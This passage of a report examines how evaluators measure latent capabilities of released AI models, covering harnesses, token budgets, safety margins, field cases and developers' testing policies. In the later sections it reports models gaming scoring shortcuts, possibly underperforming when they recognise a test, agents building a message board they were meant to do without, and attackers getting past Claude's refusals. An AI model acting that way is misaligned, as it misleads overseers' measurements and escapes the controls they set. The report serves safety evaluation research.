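Only the rise from 30% to 38% was achieved with a fixed model, since OpenAI's training changed the weights. METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it well to work as an agent, though METR still expected substantial room for improvement. It had tried only a limited set of techniques and could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's servers.

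The result, measured on GPT-4, is also a poor guide to how much some newer models could gain. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task, while some of the models AISI tested in 2026 were still improving at 50 million.

### Newer estimates

In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), the research institute Epoch AI applied the same unit to models trained to reason at length before answering. It compared these models with the ones their developers had probably started from and estimated a gain of about 10, with a range from 1 to 100. About 10% of the tests it looked at showed essentially no improvement.

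For Anthropic's Claude models, Epoch AI attributed roughly half of the gain to the new training and half to longer thinking. If the total gain is a factor of 10 and the two halves multiply, each is worth a factor of about 3. A fixed model can benefit only from the longer thinking, and the estimate of that half is uncertain because Epoch AI had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra training.

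Gains can also change with the size of the model. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes experiments on a small version of GPT-2 to test whether some improvements in training methods depend on the amount of compute. One method, layer normalisation, helped small networks in 2016 and is still common in much larger ones, but other methods may help little until a model is large. A gain measured on a small model may therefore be a poor predictor of the gain on a large one.

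Several studies from 2026 change only the software, but they measure the effect in points instead of compute. Their results differ widely. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open models in three harnesses on 642 software-repair tasks. The choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, and the choice of model explained 2.7%. These shares are small partly because most of the variation in any pass-or-fail result comes from the tasks and from chance. They correspond to typical deviations from the average success rate of up to about 3 points for harnesses and 8 for models. The harness had a larger effect on token use. One model, Kimi K3, used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another.

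By contrast, Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite results from HAL, an agent leaderboard, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another. GPT-5 also dropped 34 points between harnesses, and o4-mini dropped nearly 48. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a 27-point difference for GPT-4o on customer-service tasks, but it used only 15 tasks, so the difference is four successes.

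The HAL gaps are probably large because they are between SWE-Agent, a harness for software work, and a general-purpose harness, whereas the three harnesses in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* all suited programming. If so, a tester can miss a great deal by using a badly matched harness, but may gain little from replacing a suitable harness with another of the same kind. Neither comparison measures what a new kind of harness would add.

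The effect of tools also depends on the model. In *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), 28 models proposed scientific ideas with and without tools. Tools raised the average score by 0.34, but they lowered it by 0.18 for the weakest quarter of models and raised it by 0.76 for the strongest. A model's score without tools accounted for about half of the variation in its gain ($r = 0.69$). In software repair, however, the choice of harness made less difference to newer Claude models than to an older one. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that stronger models will gain more without data on the particular task.

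### Forecasting from weaker models

Unlike an average, a forecast can take a model's strength into account. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a way to make such forecasts without training new models. Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so three numbers per model capture about 97% of the variation in scores.

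Call these three numbers $S_m$ for a model $m$. If the model belongs to family $F$ and its training used compute $C_m$, the method assumes that

$$S_m \approx \theta_F \log C_m + \nu_F, \qquad Y_m \approx \sigma(\beta^\top S_m + \alpha),$$

where $Y_m$ is the model's score on some harder task and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The first equation lets families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. In the second, the same curve links ability to the harder task for every family.

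To forecast how much a technique would help, Ruan and colleagues fitted the second equation twice, once to scores without the technique and once to scores with it. The gap between the curves at a given ability is the predicted gain for a model of that ability. They fitted both curves to 47 weaker models and checked them on 30 stronger ones. On a set of mathematics problems, the curves accurately predicted how much the stronger models gained from step-by-step reasoning and from taking the most common of five answers. The same approach predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from weaker models' results. Ruan and colleagues also published some forecasts in May 2024, which held up well when they checked them against 20 newer models that September.

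In 2024, Snell and colleagues proposed another method, for abilities that small models do not show at all. They fine-tune small models on the relevant task with different amounts of data. Fine-tuning makes the ability appear in smaller models than usual, and the more data they use, the smaller those models can be. They then extrapolate this pattern to zero fine-tuning data to estimate how much training an ordinary model needs before the ability appears.

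Both methods forecast what a future model will do with present techniques, whereas testers of a fixed model want to know what a present model will do with future techniques. Ruan and colleagues could draw the second curve only because the technique existed and they had tried it on weaker models. Their method could save testers money when a known tool is expensive to run with a new model, but it can't predict the effect of a tool nobody has built.

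Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, address the testers' problem more directly by examining how long a forecast lasts as techniques improve. Using data from thousands of open models, they estimated the score that 98% of models with a given amount of initial training compute do not exceed. They fitted this limit to models from one period and tested it on models from the next, usually three months later. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the limit stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models kept exceeding the limit.

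For models with 13 billion weights, the estimated limit on those problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. Any latent gap could account for only a small part of that rise, because the later models had different weights. The later models had probably also received far more training for their size, since Zhang, Jin and colleagues found little improvement among models with low training compute. The researchers warn that a new kind of technique could raise the limit on any test. Their method would detect this only after the new models had appeared.

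How well forecasting works also depends on the source of the gain. Goemans and colleagues consider forecasting most promising for larger computing budgets, where scores often follow a regular curve, and less promising for new software. For restricted assets, such as a government's secret data, they note that even the present gain is hard to estimate.

### Why a typical gain makes a poor margin

Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, meaning that a developer applies protections before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. Deciding how large the buffer should be is difficult, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company's policy for leaving out the size.

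The GPT-3 example shows how a buffer based on the typical gain can fail. If solving mathematics problems were dangerous, a developer might set the danger level at the score of the version with 175 billion weights, then test the version with 6 billion. Past enhancements were typically worth a factor of 10 in training compute, so the developer might double this to 20 to be careful. The small version is a factor of 26 below the danger level, so the developer would release it without restrictions. It would then pass the danger level once somebody added the verifier.

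The developer may have estimated the typical gain accurately, but it should have set the margin to cover the largest gain. If a margin equals the median gain, each new enhancement has an even chance of exceeding it. With five independent enhancements after release, the chance that at least one exceeds the margin is $1-0.5^5$, or about 97%.

A more cautious developer could set the margin at the largest gain ever recorded. Suppose that it has $n$ past gains and that $m$ more will follow from the same distribution. Each of the $n+m$ gains is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that a future gain exceeds every past one is

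$$\frac{m}{n+m}.$$

Davidson and colleagues made 13 estimates of past gains. Five further enhancements would have a 28% chance of including a larger gain than any of these, and 13 would have a 50% chance. The largest gain in the survey, above 3,900, came from training GPT-3 to follow instructions. A developer who required a margin that wide could hardly release anything. The same training also brought no gain on many other tests.

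Enhancements also overlap, which makes these calculations too pessimistic in one respect. Two fivefold gains need not combine into a 25-fold gain if both correct the same mistakes. Davidson and colleagues describe a programming system, AlphaCode, to which its developers added six techniques one after another. Three of the six slightly lowered the success rate, and all six together gave about a sixfold gain. But letting the system then try a million programs per problem instead of a thousand gave a further gain of more than 100-fold.

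Surveys also probably overstate the typical gain, because researchers rarely publish enhancements that fail. They can still understate the largest future gain, because the people and models that build enhancements keep improving. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, GPT-5.4-mini gained 0.17 in accuracy from harnesses it built for itself, and considerably more from harnesses that stronger models built for it. If better builders arrive after a model's release, future gains will not come from the same distribution as past ones, and the formula above will be too optimistic.

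A margin is easier to defend when it covers one foreseeable change and is based on measurements of the model itself. In AISI's example of a model tested with up to 50 million tokens, each doubling of the token budget adds about 5.4 points on average. If tokens became ten times cheaper, the same money would buy 3.3 more doublings. If the average gain per doubling stayed the same, a developer who tested at 50 million tokens would then need a margin of about 18 points.

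## Observations of released models in new surroundings

A safety margin covers changes that a developer expects. Researchers can learn about unplanned changes by looking at what people have done with models after release, but these cases are easy to overinterpret. A product may improve because the company replaced the model and kept the name, or people may announce an ability as new when testers had already recorded it.

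A field case is good evidence of a latent capability only if it meets three conditions. The model's weights must stay the same, because new weights could explain the improvement. Someone must identify what changed around the model. There must also be a record of earlier test results on a similar task, to show that the ability was missing before. Researchers who compare harnesses in an experiment can arrange all this in advance. In the field, the first condition is easiest to meet with open models, because anyone can keep a copy of the weights. People who use a model through a company's servers depend on the company's version labels, and one label can cover several sets of weights.

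Published comparisons often lack one of the conditions needed to measure how much new surroundings improved a fixed model. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected OpenAI's Codex model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genetics test, against 0.00 to 0.44 for language models without such tools. Because that range covers several models, it does not show how much the databases improved Codex's score. Goemans and colleagues mention a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, that matched larger reasoning models when researchers used a new method of applying computation to each answer. The name identifies the model's version, but the comparison with larger models does not show how much the small one improved.

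### A phrase that raised arithmetic scores

The best-documented case needed no new software. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI already offered to customers. They put the words "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's answer to each question and let it write out its reasoning. They then gave the reasoning back to the model in a second prompt and asked for the final answer. For comparison, they also asked the model for the answer directly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of their 12 tests.

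| Test | Direct answer | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (word problems with several steps) | 17.7 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K (harder word problems) | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2 | 57.6 |
| Tracking three shuffled objects | 31.3 | 52.4 |
| AddSub (easy arithmetic) | 72.2 | 69.6 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8 | 64.6 |

The phrase helped with problems that take several steps, but not with easy arithmetic or everyday knowledge. This fits the theoretical results on transformers that write out intermediate steps.

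Some of the other gains are less reliable. On StrategyQA, a yes-or-no test, the score rose from 12.7% to 54.8%, but guessing would give about 50%. When Kojima and colleagues reworded the request for the final answer, the score without the phrase was 54.3%, and adding the phrase no longer helped. The low starting score therefore came from a badly worded request. The same rewording made little difference on MultiArith and GSM8K, so those gains are more trustworthy.

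A tester who gave the model only example questions and answers would still have missed most of the ability. The model scored 33.8% on MultiArith with eight such examples in the prompt, and 93.0% with eight that also showed the reasoning. If question-and-answer examples had been the testers' best method, the latent gap $G$ would have been at least 59 points. Testers who used the phrase alone would still have fallen 14 points short of the 93.0% score.

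OpenAI had probably not trained the model to use this technique. According to Kojima and colleagues, its training data ended in June 2021, before the 2022 papers on step-by-step prompting. A model can evidently gain a great deal from a technique that its developer did not anticipate. In the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, by contrast, OpenAI had trained its models to use the missing features.

The case meets the conditions on version and surroundings, since Kojima and colleagues ran both prompts on the same named model in April and May 2022. The record of earlier tests is weaker, because the low scores come from their own runs after release and we don't know what OpenAI had found before release. Kojima and colleagues also note that the earlier work on step-by-step examples reported no scores without examples.

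Nobody had to build anything for this improvement, and testers could have typed the five-word phrase on the day of release. In that sense, the infrastructure existed and they left it out. But an inventory of available tools would not have included the phrase, and testers could have learned that it worked only by trying it or something like it.

### Two clinical trials with GPT-4

A model's surroundings also include the people who use it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final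 diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

The physicians with GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it (interval 2 to 30). The physicians had received no training in writing prompts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of such studies, lists several possible explanations, including poor prompts and physicians who dismissed correct suggestions, and notes that the trial tested none of them.

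A year later, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, redesigned how physicians and the model worked together. Their long instructions told the model to analyse each case independently, compare its analysis with the physician's, point out disagreements and criticise both. Some physicians saw the model's analysis first. Others wrote their answers, then read the model's and could revise their own.

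| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | November–December 2023 | December 2024–January 2025 |
| Physicians | 50 | 70 |
| Model, as named | GPT-4 in ChatGPT Plus | GPT-4 with custom instructions |
| Physicians without the model | 74% | 75% |
| Physicians with the model | 76% | 85% (model first), 82% (model second) |
| Model alone | 92% | 89.5% |
| Physicians who used generative AI at least weekly | 16% | 39% |

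The scores in the first trial and both scores for the model alone are medians, and the rest are averages. The two trials used the same cases and scoring rules. Lin concludes that the workflow changed while the model stayed the same.

Neither trial documents that the model stayed the same. Both Goh and colleagues and Everett and colleagues name only GPT-4. Everett and colleagues ran it as a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with special instructions. An undated post on OpenAI's user forum, *What models are my custom GPTs using?*, says that OpenAI had switched all custom GPTs from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o. 9to5Mac's *You can now create custom GPTs with any OpenAI model* also implies that custom GPTs ran on GPT-4o before OpenAI let users choose the model. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, after the first trial ended.

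Further evidence is that some of the same researchers chose GPT-4o when they reran the second trial's cases in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026). None of this proves which model the physicians used, but the two trials probably used different weights.

The published version of the second trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, acknowledges that OpenAI may have updated the model between the two trials. But it attributes the physicians' gains to the workflow rather than a better model, because the model alone scored about the same in both. This is a reasonable argument against a large change in diagnostic skill, but a weaker one against a change in how well the model converses, since two models that diagnose equally well can differ in how well they explain a disagreement.

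The physicians also differed between the trials (last row of the table), and the difference in the size of the effect is uncertain. Seeing the model's analysis first added 9.9 points in the second trial, 7.9 more than access to GPT-4 added in the first. If we treat the trials as independent, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 0 to 16 points. For physicians who saw the analysis second, the difference between trials is 4.8 points, with an interval from about −2 to 11.

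The second comparison in the later trial also has a weakness. The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the physicians who later revised them, so some of their improvement to 82% could come from looking at the case again. The 85% is more reliable evidence that the system helped, because the trial randomly chose which physicians saw the model's analysis first.

The trials meet the condition about earlier tests but not the one about versions, and the workflow was not the only change in the model's surroundings. They are still useful to people who test models for dangerous abilities by measuring how much a chatbot helps volunteers. In the first trial, the model diagnosed well on its own, but physicians with access to it gained almost nothing. Testers who measured only the physicians could have concluded that the model was of little use. A small gain in such a test applies only to the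 users and interface tested, so testers should also report how the model performs alone.

A model's score alone is not always a good guide to what a team will achieve with it, because people can also make a model worse. In a sample of cases from the second trial, the model's supposedly independent analysis repeated all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the model had seen them, and 3% of the time when it had not. Lopez and colleagues tested the effect on 61 published hospital cases, using 21 configurations of eight models. When a simulated physician's list omitted the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average, and GPT-4o included it 29.8 points less often.

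An expert's list raised the average by 20.4 points. That list contained the correct diagnosis, though, so some of the improvement came from copying. In every condition, the models had instructions to work independently.

### Systems that attack or test software

In 2024, Google's Big Sleep, a system with a code browser and a debugger (a tool for examining a program while it runs), found a security flaw unknown to the software's makers. Goemans and colleagues describe it as the first agent based on a language model to do so. Nobody had published the flaw, so the model could not have memorised a description of it, which makes this unusually good evidence in that respect.

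The model's new surroundings in Big Sleep are clear, but Goemans and colleagues report neither the model's version nor its results without the tools. We can conclude from their account that a model with a debugger found a real flaw, but not how much the debugger helped. Programmers had used debuggers for decades, and Google developed both the model and the system around it. Big Sleep is therefore an example of existing infrastructure that a developer could have included in its tests.

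Goemans and colleagues use the case to argue that a developer may not find the best harness before release. Many outside teams have also built systems that search for security flaws, which supports the argument because one developer would have to anticipate all their work.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its Claude models in an espionage campaign. Goemans and colleagues attribute the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had built a complex harness around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. This case involved a real adversary with its own reasons to make the system work, unlike a laboratory demonstration.

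The campaign is harder to interpret as a test of the model. The attackers brought a harness, their own expertise and perhaps private information, and they may have needed a way around the model's refusals. Any of these could explain the result, and outsiders cannot repeat the campaign with one of them removed. The campaign is strong evidence that capable people will build elaborate software around a released model, but weak evidence about how much of the result earlier tests had missed.

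### Agents with memory and company

OpenClaw is open-source software that turns an existing model into an agent with lasting memory, stored outside the model's weights. Moltbook is a network where such agents can read and answer one another's posts. Both attracted wide attention in early 2026 because they let models that people already used refer to their past interactions and communicate with other agents.

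Agents are known to have posted and replied on the network, but it is much harder to infer anything about a model from a particular post. People wrote or staged some of the posts. An agent's owner could also tell it what to write, and a reader could not distinguish the result from a post the agent had composed without instructions. A striking post is evidence about the model only if the agent's full record is available, including its instructions and the version of the model that was running.

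Even a genuine post may not show a new capability, because a language model can write a plausible message from one machine to another if a user asks for it. The network would then have prompted the model to use an ability already visible in ordinary chat. Success at a task that requires memory or other agents would be better evidence, such as a long job that several agents finish by dividing the work but that one agent fails to finish alone.

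OpenClaw and Moltbook thus meet only the condition about surroundings. Different agents could run different models, and there is no earlier test result to compare the posts with. Testers could also have easily simulated the basic arrangement before release by giving 50 copies of a model their own notes and a shared file for messages. But they could not have reproduced thousands of strangers with their own aims and instructions, some of whom were trying to produce something that would attract attention.

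Models can also build infrastructure themselves. METR reported that agents in a July 2026 evaluation had set up their own message board, although they were supposed to work separately. A tester's list of the tools available to a model may therefore be out of date before the test ends.

### Whether a better test would have found the capability

Field cases are most useful for discovering surroundings that testers did not think of. Thousands of users try things that no evaluation team would list, and testers can add whatever succeeds to their next round of tests. After Kojima and colleagues published their results, anyone could easily test a model by asking it to reason step by step.

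We cannot tell from a success in the field whether a better test would have found the capability earlier. That depends on what the testers could have tried with the knowledge and money they had at the time. Goemans and colleagues are surely right that developers cannot predict every use of their models, but these cases only weakly support the stronger claim that the capabilities were impossible to find. Words, debuggers, notes and message boards were all available when the models came out, and a redesigned medical workflow needed only new instructions.

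Timing may explain why there is no clear case of unforeseeable infrastructure. People can combine existing parts within weeks of a release, while a new kind of infrastructure may take years to arrive. By then, most users will have moved to a newer model, and perhaps nobody will check what the old one could do with the new infrastructure. Field reports, like engineering histories, are also biased towards successes.

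Researchers could attempt the missing comparison by keeping old models and searching them again for unused capabilities. Human testers would find it hard to forget what they have learned since, but they could let the old model rewrite its own harness, as in the experiments on software repair. Without internet access, the model would have no information about tools invented after its training ended. If its search still produced something like the later improvement, testers could probably have found it before release. A failed search would leave the question open, because good human testers might have done better.

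## What developers, evaluators and regulators do before and after release

The evidence so far suggests a practical order for searching a model for latent capabilities. Testers could first list the model's possible inputs and outputs, give it the best harness available, raise its budget until scores level off, and stand in for tools it lacks. They could then fine-tune a copy, report the best result as a lower bound, add a safety margin, and test again when the systems around the model change. Companies and governments have published guidance on much of this, but it covers existing tools more than missing ones.

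### Choosing what to look for

Testers could use a list of a model's inputs and outputs to identify which future tools could work with the model unchanged. A model that reads text and images and writes text can use any machine that accepts written commands and returns text or images. It could not directly steer a robot arm that needs a new motor signal every few milliseconds, so testers could leave that arm out unless they expect someone to write a program that translates between the model and the arm.

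In its playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI says reports should give the model's reasoning setting, the tools it could use, its harness and its safeguards. These details cover only the system that was tested, and the playbook has no step for listing everything someone could connect to the model.

Official guidance tends to start from the purpose of the test. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, has written a best-practice document for outside evaluators that starts, after a short introduction, with the objectives of an evaluation and how to choose tests that serve them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, lists dangers that the company's reports must cover, including chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research.

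Testers can work backwards from a harm to find what infrastructure a model would need to contribute to it. If a weapon takes six steps to make, they can ask what the model would need at each step and who might supply it. They will still miss abilities that nobody has linked to a harm. A list of inputs and outputs might reveal some of these, so it is worth doing both.

### Harnesses and budgets

OpenAI recommends choosing a harness to suit the test's purpose. To estimate how much a model can do, testers should use the harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably be expected to use. To compare models, they should keep the setup the same, and to test safeguards, they should try the strongest attack that a realistic attacker could manage. OpenAI also asks outside testers to run at least a baseline in Codex, its programming agent, rather than rely only on a stripped-down interface.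 It says a separate harness for each task and model would be ideal but is impractical at present. This may be changing, since the models in Yang and colleagues' experiments rewrote their own harnesses using only 20 practice tasks.

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, gives a checklist for drawing out a model's capabilities. Testers first measure a baseline and run a pilot study. They then try prompts that break a task into parts, give the model tools such as a command line, and generate several answers and keep only the best. They fix obvious failures, avoid leaking test material, and record techniques that did not work so that colleagues don't repeat them. In October 2025, the institute published an article in its *Science of Evaluations* series on why its testers analyse transcripts of agents' runs.

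Testers sometimes fail to use even well-known techniques. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic methods such as step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several answers. Kojima and colleagues had published their step-by-step phrase two years earlier, and anyone could add it to a prompt. Anthropic judged that the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low, and said it had begun to track such gaps.

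Testers next raise the budget until scores level off, but they often run out of money first. OpenAI cites an AISI test on a simulated network in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the end. When testers can measure success over repeated attempts, OpenAI wants them to report the expected cost per success as well as the success rate, because a low rate can still matter if an attacker can afford many attempts.

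### Missing tools and altered copies

Neither OpenAI's playbook nor the proposals of Goemans and colleagues include a step for imitating a tool that nobody has built. The closest documented practices use things that already exist. AISI's protocol includes groups of copies that criticise or debate one another, which could represent some of the partners a model will have after release. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with national security authorities on tests that include restricted assets, such as secret data. Testers would then have the real asset instead of a stand-in, but Goemans and colleagues warn that each asset is so unusual that the results would be hard to generalise.

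Imitating a tool need not be expensive. At two minutes a step, a person with an answer key could check 20 runs of the fifty-step task in about 33 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost $3,300, close to the estimated $3,600 for running AISI's 71 cyber exercises five times each. Deciding which tool to imitate is harder. Testers could start with the runs that nearly succeeded and look for the single piece of help that would have let each one succeed.

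METR (2024) gives the clearest advice on fine-tuning. It recommends that testers consider what fine-tuning would add if the developer publishes the weights, a thief steals them, or the developer's own employees could modify the model. METR adds that even when nobody outside can fine-tune the model, it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompts and tools might achieve. Active elicitation also helps outside evaluators, who may worry that a developer has adjusted a model to fail their particular tasks while keeping the underlying ability. The more ways they try to bring the ability out, the harder it is for the developer to hide it.

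OpenAI's playbook does not mention fine-tuning. It recommends that evaluators report how many samples were spoiled by refusals. Readers can then see that a score may be too low, but not how much higher it would have been without the refusals.

### Reporting a lower bound

If performance is still improving when the test ends, OpenAI wants the report to call the result a lower bound and describe it as performance with the harness and budget used. It also calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure, because the resulting score does not measure the capability being tested.

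A lower bound is subject to chance. If a model succeeds in 6 of 20 runs, the observed rate is 30%, but testers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is at least about 14%. They also have to check that the successes were real. OpenAI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, which at first suggested a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tasks or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Testers who had reported "at least 13 hours" as a cautious estimate would have been wrong.

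Models may also underperform when they recognise a test. Apollo, another outside evaluator, gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its release or lead its developer to remove some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the samples without that threat. If a model did underperform, its score would still be a valid lower bound on its ability, but the gap between the two would be larger, and testers cannot easily tell by how much.

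Developers could add a safety margin for that gap, but they have struggled to set one. Anthropic's early policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer". In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. If the sixfold factor referred to training compute, as the name suggests, it would also have been too small to cover several of the past gains that Davidson and colleagues collected.

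Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the company could release a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from a threshold. Under version 3.4, developers should make a strong argument for safety, but they can decide how to evaluate the thresholds. Leaving the method open is more honest than setting a number nobody can justify, but it makes it harder for outsiders to say that the margin was too small.

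### What triggers a new test

*The Elicitation Game* notes that people have drawn out latent capabilities from models in numerous cases, sometimes long after release. Whether a developer would reassess such a model depends on its rules for repeating assessments. The table shows when version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires a new published risk analysis, and where others have proposed more.

| What has changed | What Anthropic's policy requires | Proposals that go further |
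|---|---|---|
| The company releases a new model | An analysis, if the model is significantly more capable than all those already analysed | Amodei: assess risks before training starts, with mandatory outside testing |
| The company uses a new model internally | An analysis within 30 days of finding that its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those already analysed | Amodei: assess risks before internal use |
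| An existing model receives more training | No separate trigger; the rules above apply if the result is capable or risky enough | Goemans and colleagues: monitor models that keep learning after release |
| Time passes | A report every three to six months, covering all publicly deployed models | Goemans and colleagues: evaluate continuously |
| New infrastructure appears around an unchanged model | No separate trigger | Goemans and colleagues, Redwood Research: test again as methods improve |

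The requirement for periodic reports is the rule most likely to cover the effects of a new harness. Each report must include evaluation results for every model it covers, so Anthropic could test old models in new harnesses each time. But the policy does not require this, and a report could rely on earlier results. The rule for internal models depends on risk rather than on when Anthropic trained the model, so a new harness might bring a model under it, but the policy has no explicit provision for this.

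Even a company that retested for every report could be slow to notice a change. Anthropic published its most recent Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. A powerful harness released on 16 July would have fallen outside that report, and the next was not due until mid-February 2027, seven months later, though Anthropic could act sooner. Shorter intervals also have drawbacks. Anthropic's first policy required it to repeat its evaluations every three months, and it once missed the deadline by three days because its teams were improving their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

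Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from automating research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November 2026, based on the models it expected to build rather than those it had observed. According to a document dated the day before, Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company called this assessment uncertain. The decision concerned future models rather than new tools for an existing one, but a developer could write a similar rule for tools and tighten its safeguards when it expects a harness that would make a current model dangerous.

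According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and such frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Goemans and colleagues say that the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic focus on the period before release, and that much regulation focuses on decisions to develop or deploy a model. They also note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires monitoring once a model is on the market. Such monitoring could alert a developer to a new harness even if the model has not changed.

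Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed stricter legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on its safeguards and on how its developers test them. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the plan would have government agencies or licensed organisations test frontier models, and regulators could block a release or stop a company from using a model internally. These checks would apply when a company trains or deploys a new frontier model. They would be much stronger than a voluntary policy, but a test at that point would not cover a tool invented a year later.

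### What an attacker could achieve with given resources

No developer can test every attainable harness and budget. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest a narrower question, which they say developers increasingly ask: what could an actor with given resources elicit from the model in a given time? In the notation used for the latent gap, let $\mathcal{A}(r,t)$ be the set of surroundings and budgets that someone with resources $r$ could assemble within time $t$. The testers then want to know

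$$\max_{(E,b)\in\mathcal{A}(r,t)} P(w,E,b).$$

The set is still large, but the testers can leave out whatever the actor could not afford, build or steal. AISI's protocol similarly sorts malicious actors by their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the field and access to computing power. Anthropic's policy describes two such actors for chemical and biological weapons. One has a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science. The other is a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates. The policy details their resources but sets no time limit.

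Specifying the attacker and their budget can change how testers interpret a result. The simulated company attack The Last Ones costs about $80 per run. If a model succeeds in 5% of runs and the runs are independent, testers who run it five times have a 77% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker with $10,000 could pay for 125 runs and would have a 99.8% chance of at least one success. A real attacker would do worse if the first failures alerted the defenders, but the testers' five failures would still be a poor guide to this attacker's chances.

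Testers can allow for an attacker's larger budget more easily than for the passage of time. A test today can show what an attacker could do this month, but to cover the next two years, testers have to guess which harnesses will be public by then. Goemans and colleagues accept that developers may not be able to anticipate everything even with this standard. It works well for larger budgets and existing tools, but for unforeseen tools it mainly helps testers decide whose access to consider.

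### Watching models after release

Because of this uncertainty, Goemans and colleagues want developers to keep watching for new techniques after release. Developers could follow social media, code-sharing sites and public leaderboards for AI agents, including tests of programming and hacking. When a new technique appears, they would re-evaluate their released models. They could also exchange information about attackers with other companies.

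This is a sensible response to the field cases, in which outsiders found techniques that developers could then have tested within days. But attackers have no reason to publish a harness that works. People who do publish one will also often try it on the newest models, so a leaderboard may never show how an older model performs with it. The older model's developer would have to run that test.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also watch how customers use it. In 2024, Anthropic described a plan to have a small, cheap model scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model for closer analysis. Anthropic designed this to catch misuse, but records of the conversations could also show that customers had begun to use a model in a new way, such as leaving it to work for days.

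Model developers do not monitor everyone who adds something to their models, so Goemans and colleagues propose rules for others, starting with companies that build products on top of models. Most of these products, such as language-learning apps, do not make a model more dangerous. But if a product is much more capable than its base model, its maker is best placed to test it, and could evaluate it and add safeguards as model developers do. A regulator would first have to identify these few products among a very large number. Model developers could help by explaining what their own tests covered.

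Goemans and colleagues suggest limiting what each autonomous agent can access, giving it an identifier that shows whose agent it is, and setting common rules for how agents communicate. They also call for testing several agents together, because testing one model alone cannot show whether many copies would collude or interfere with one another.

Cloud companies, which rent out the computers that models run on, could check who their customers are, scan some activity for signs of misuse, or look for unusual patterns of computation. Goemans and colleagues say the obstacles include privacy law, technical limits and cost. They also doubt that misuse would always need enough computing power to stand out. AISI's results support that doubt, because its cyber runs with a cap of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, which a cloud company would hardly notice. Goemans and colleagues think the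 signals would be more useful in combination, for example when a spike in computation coincides with a warning about dangerous content.

### Whether the base model still matters most

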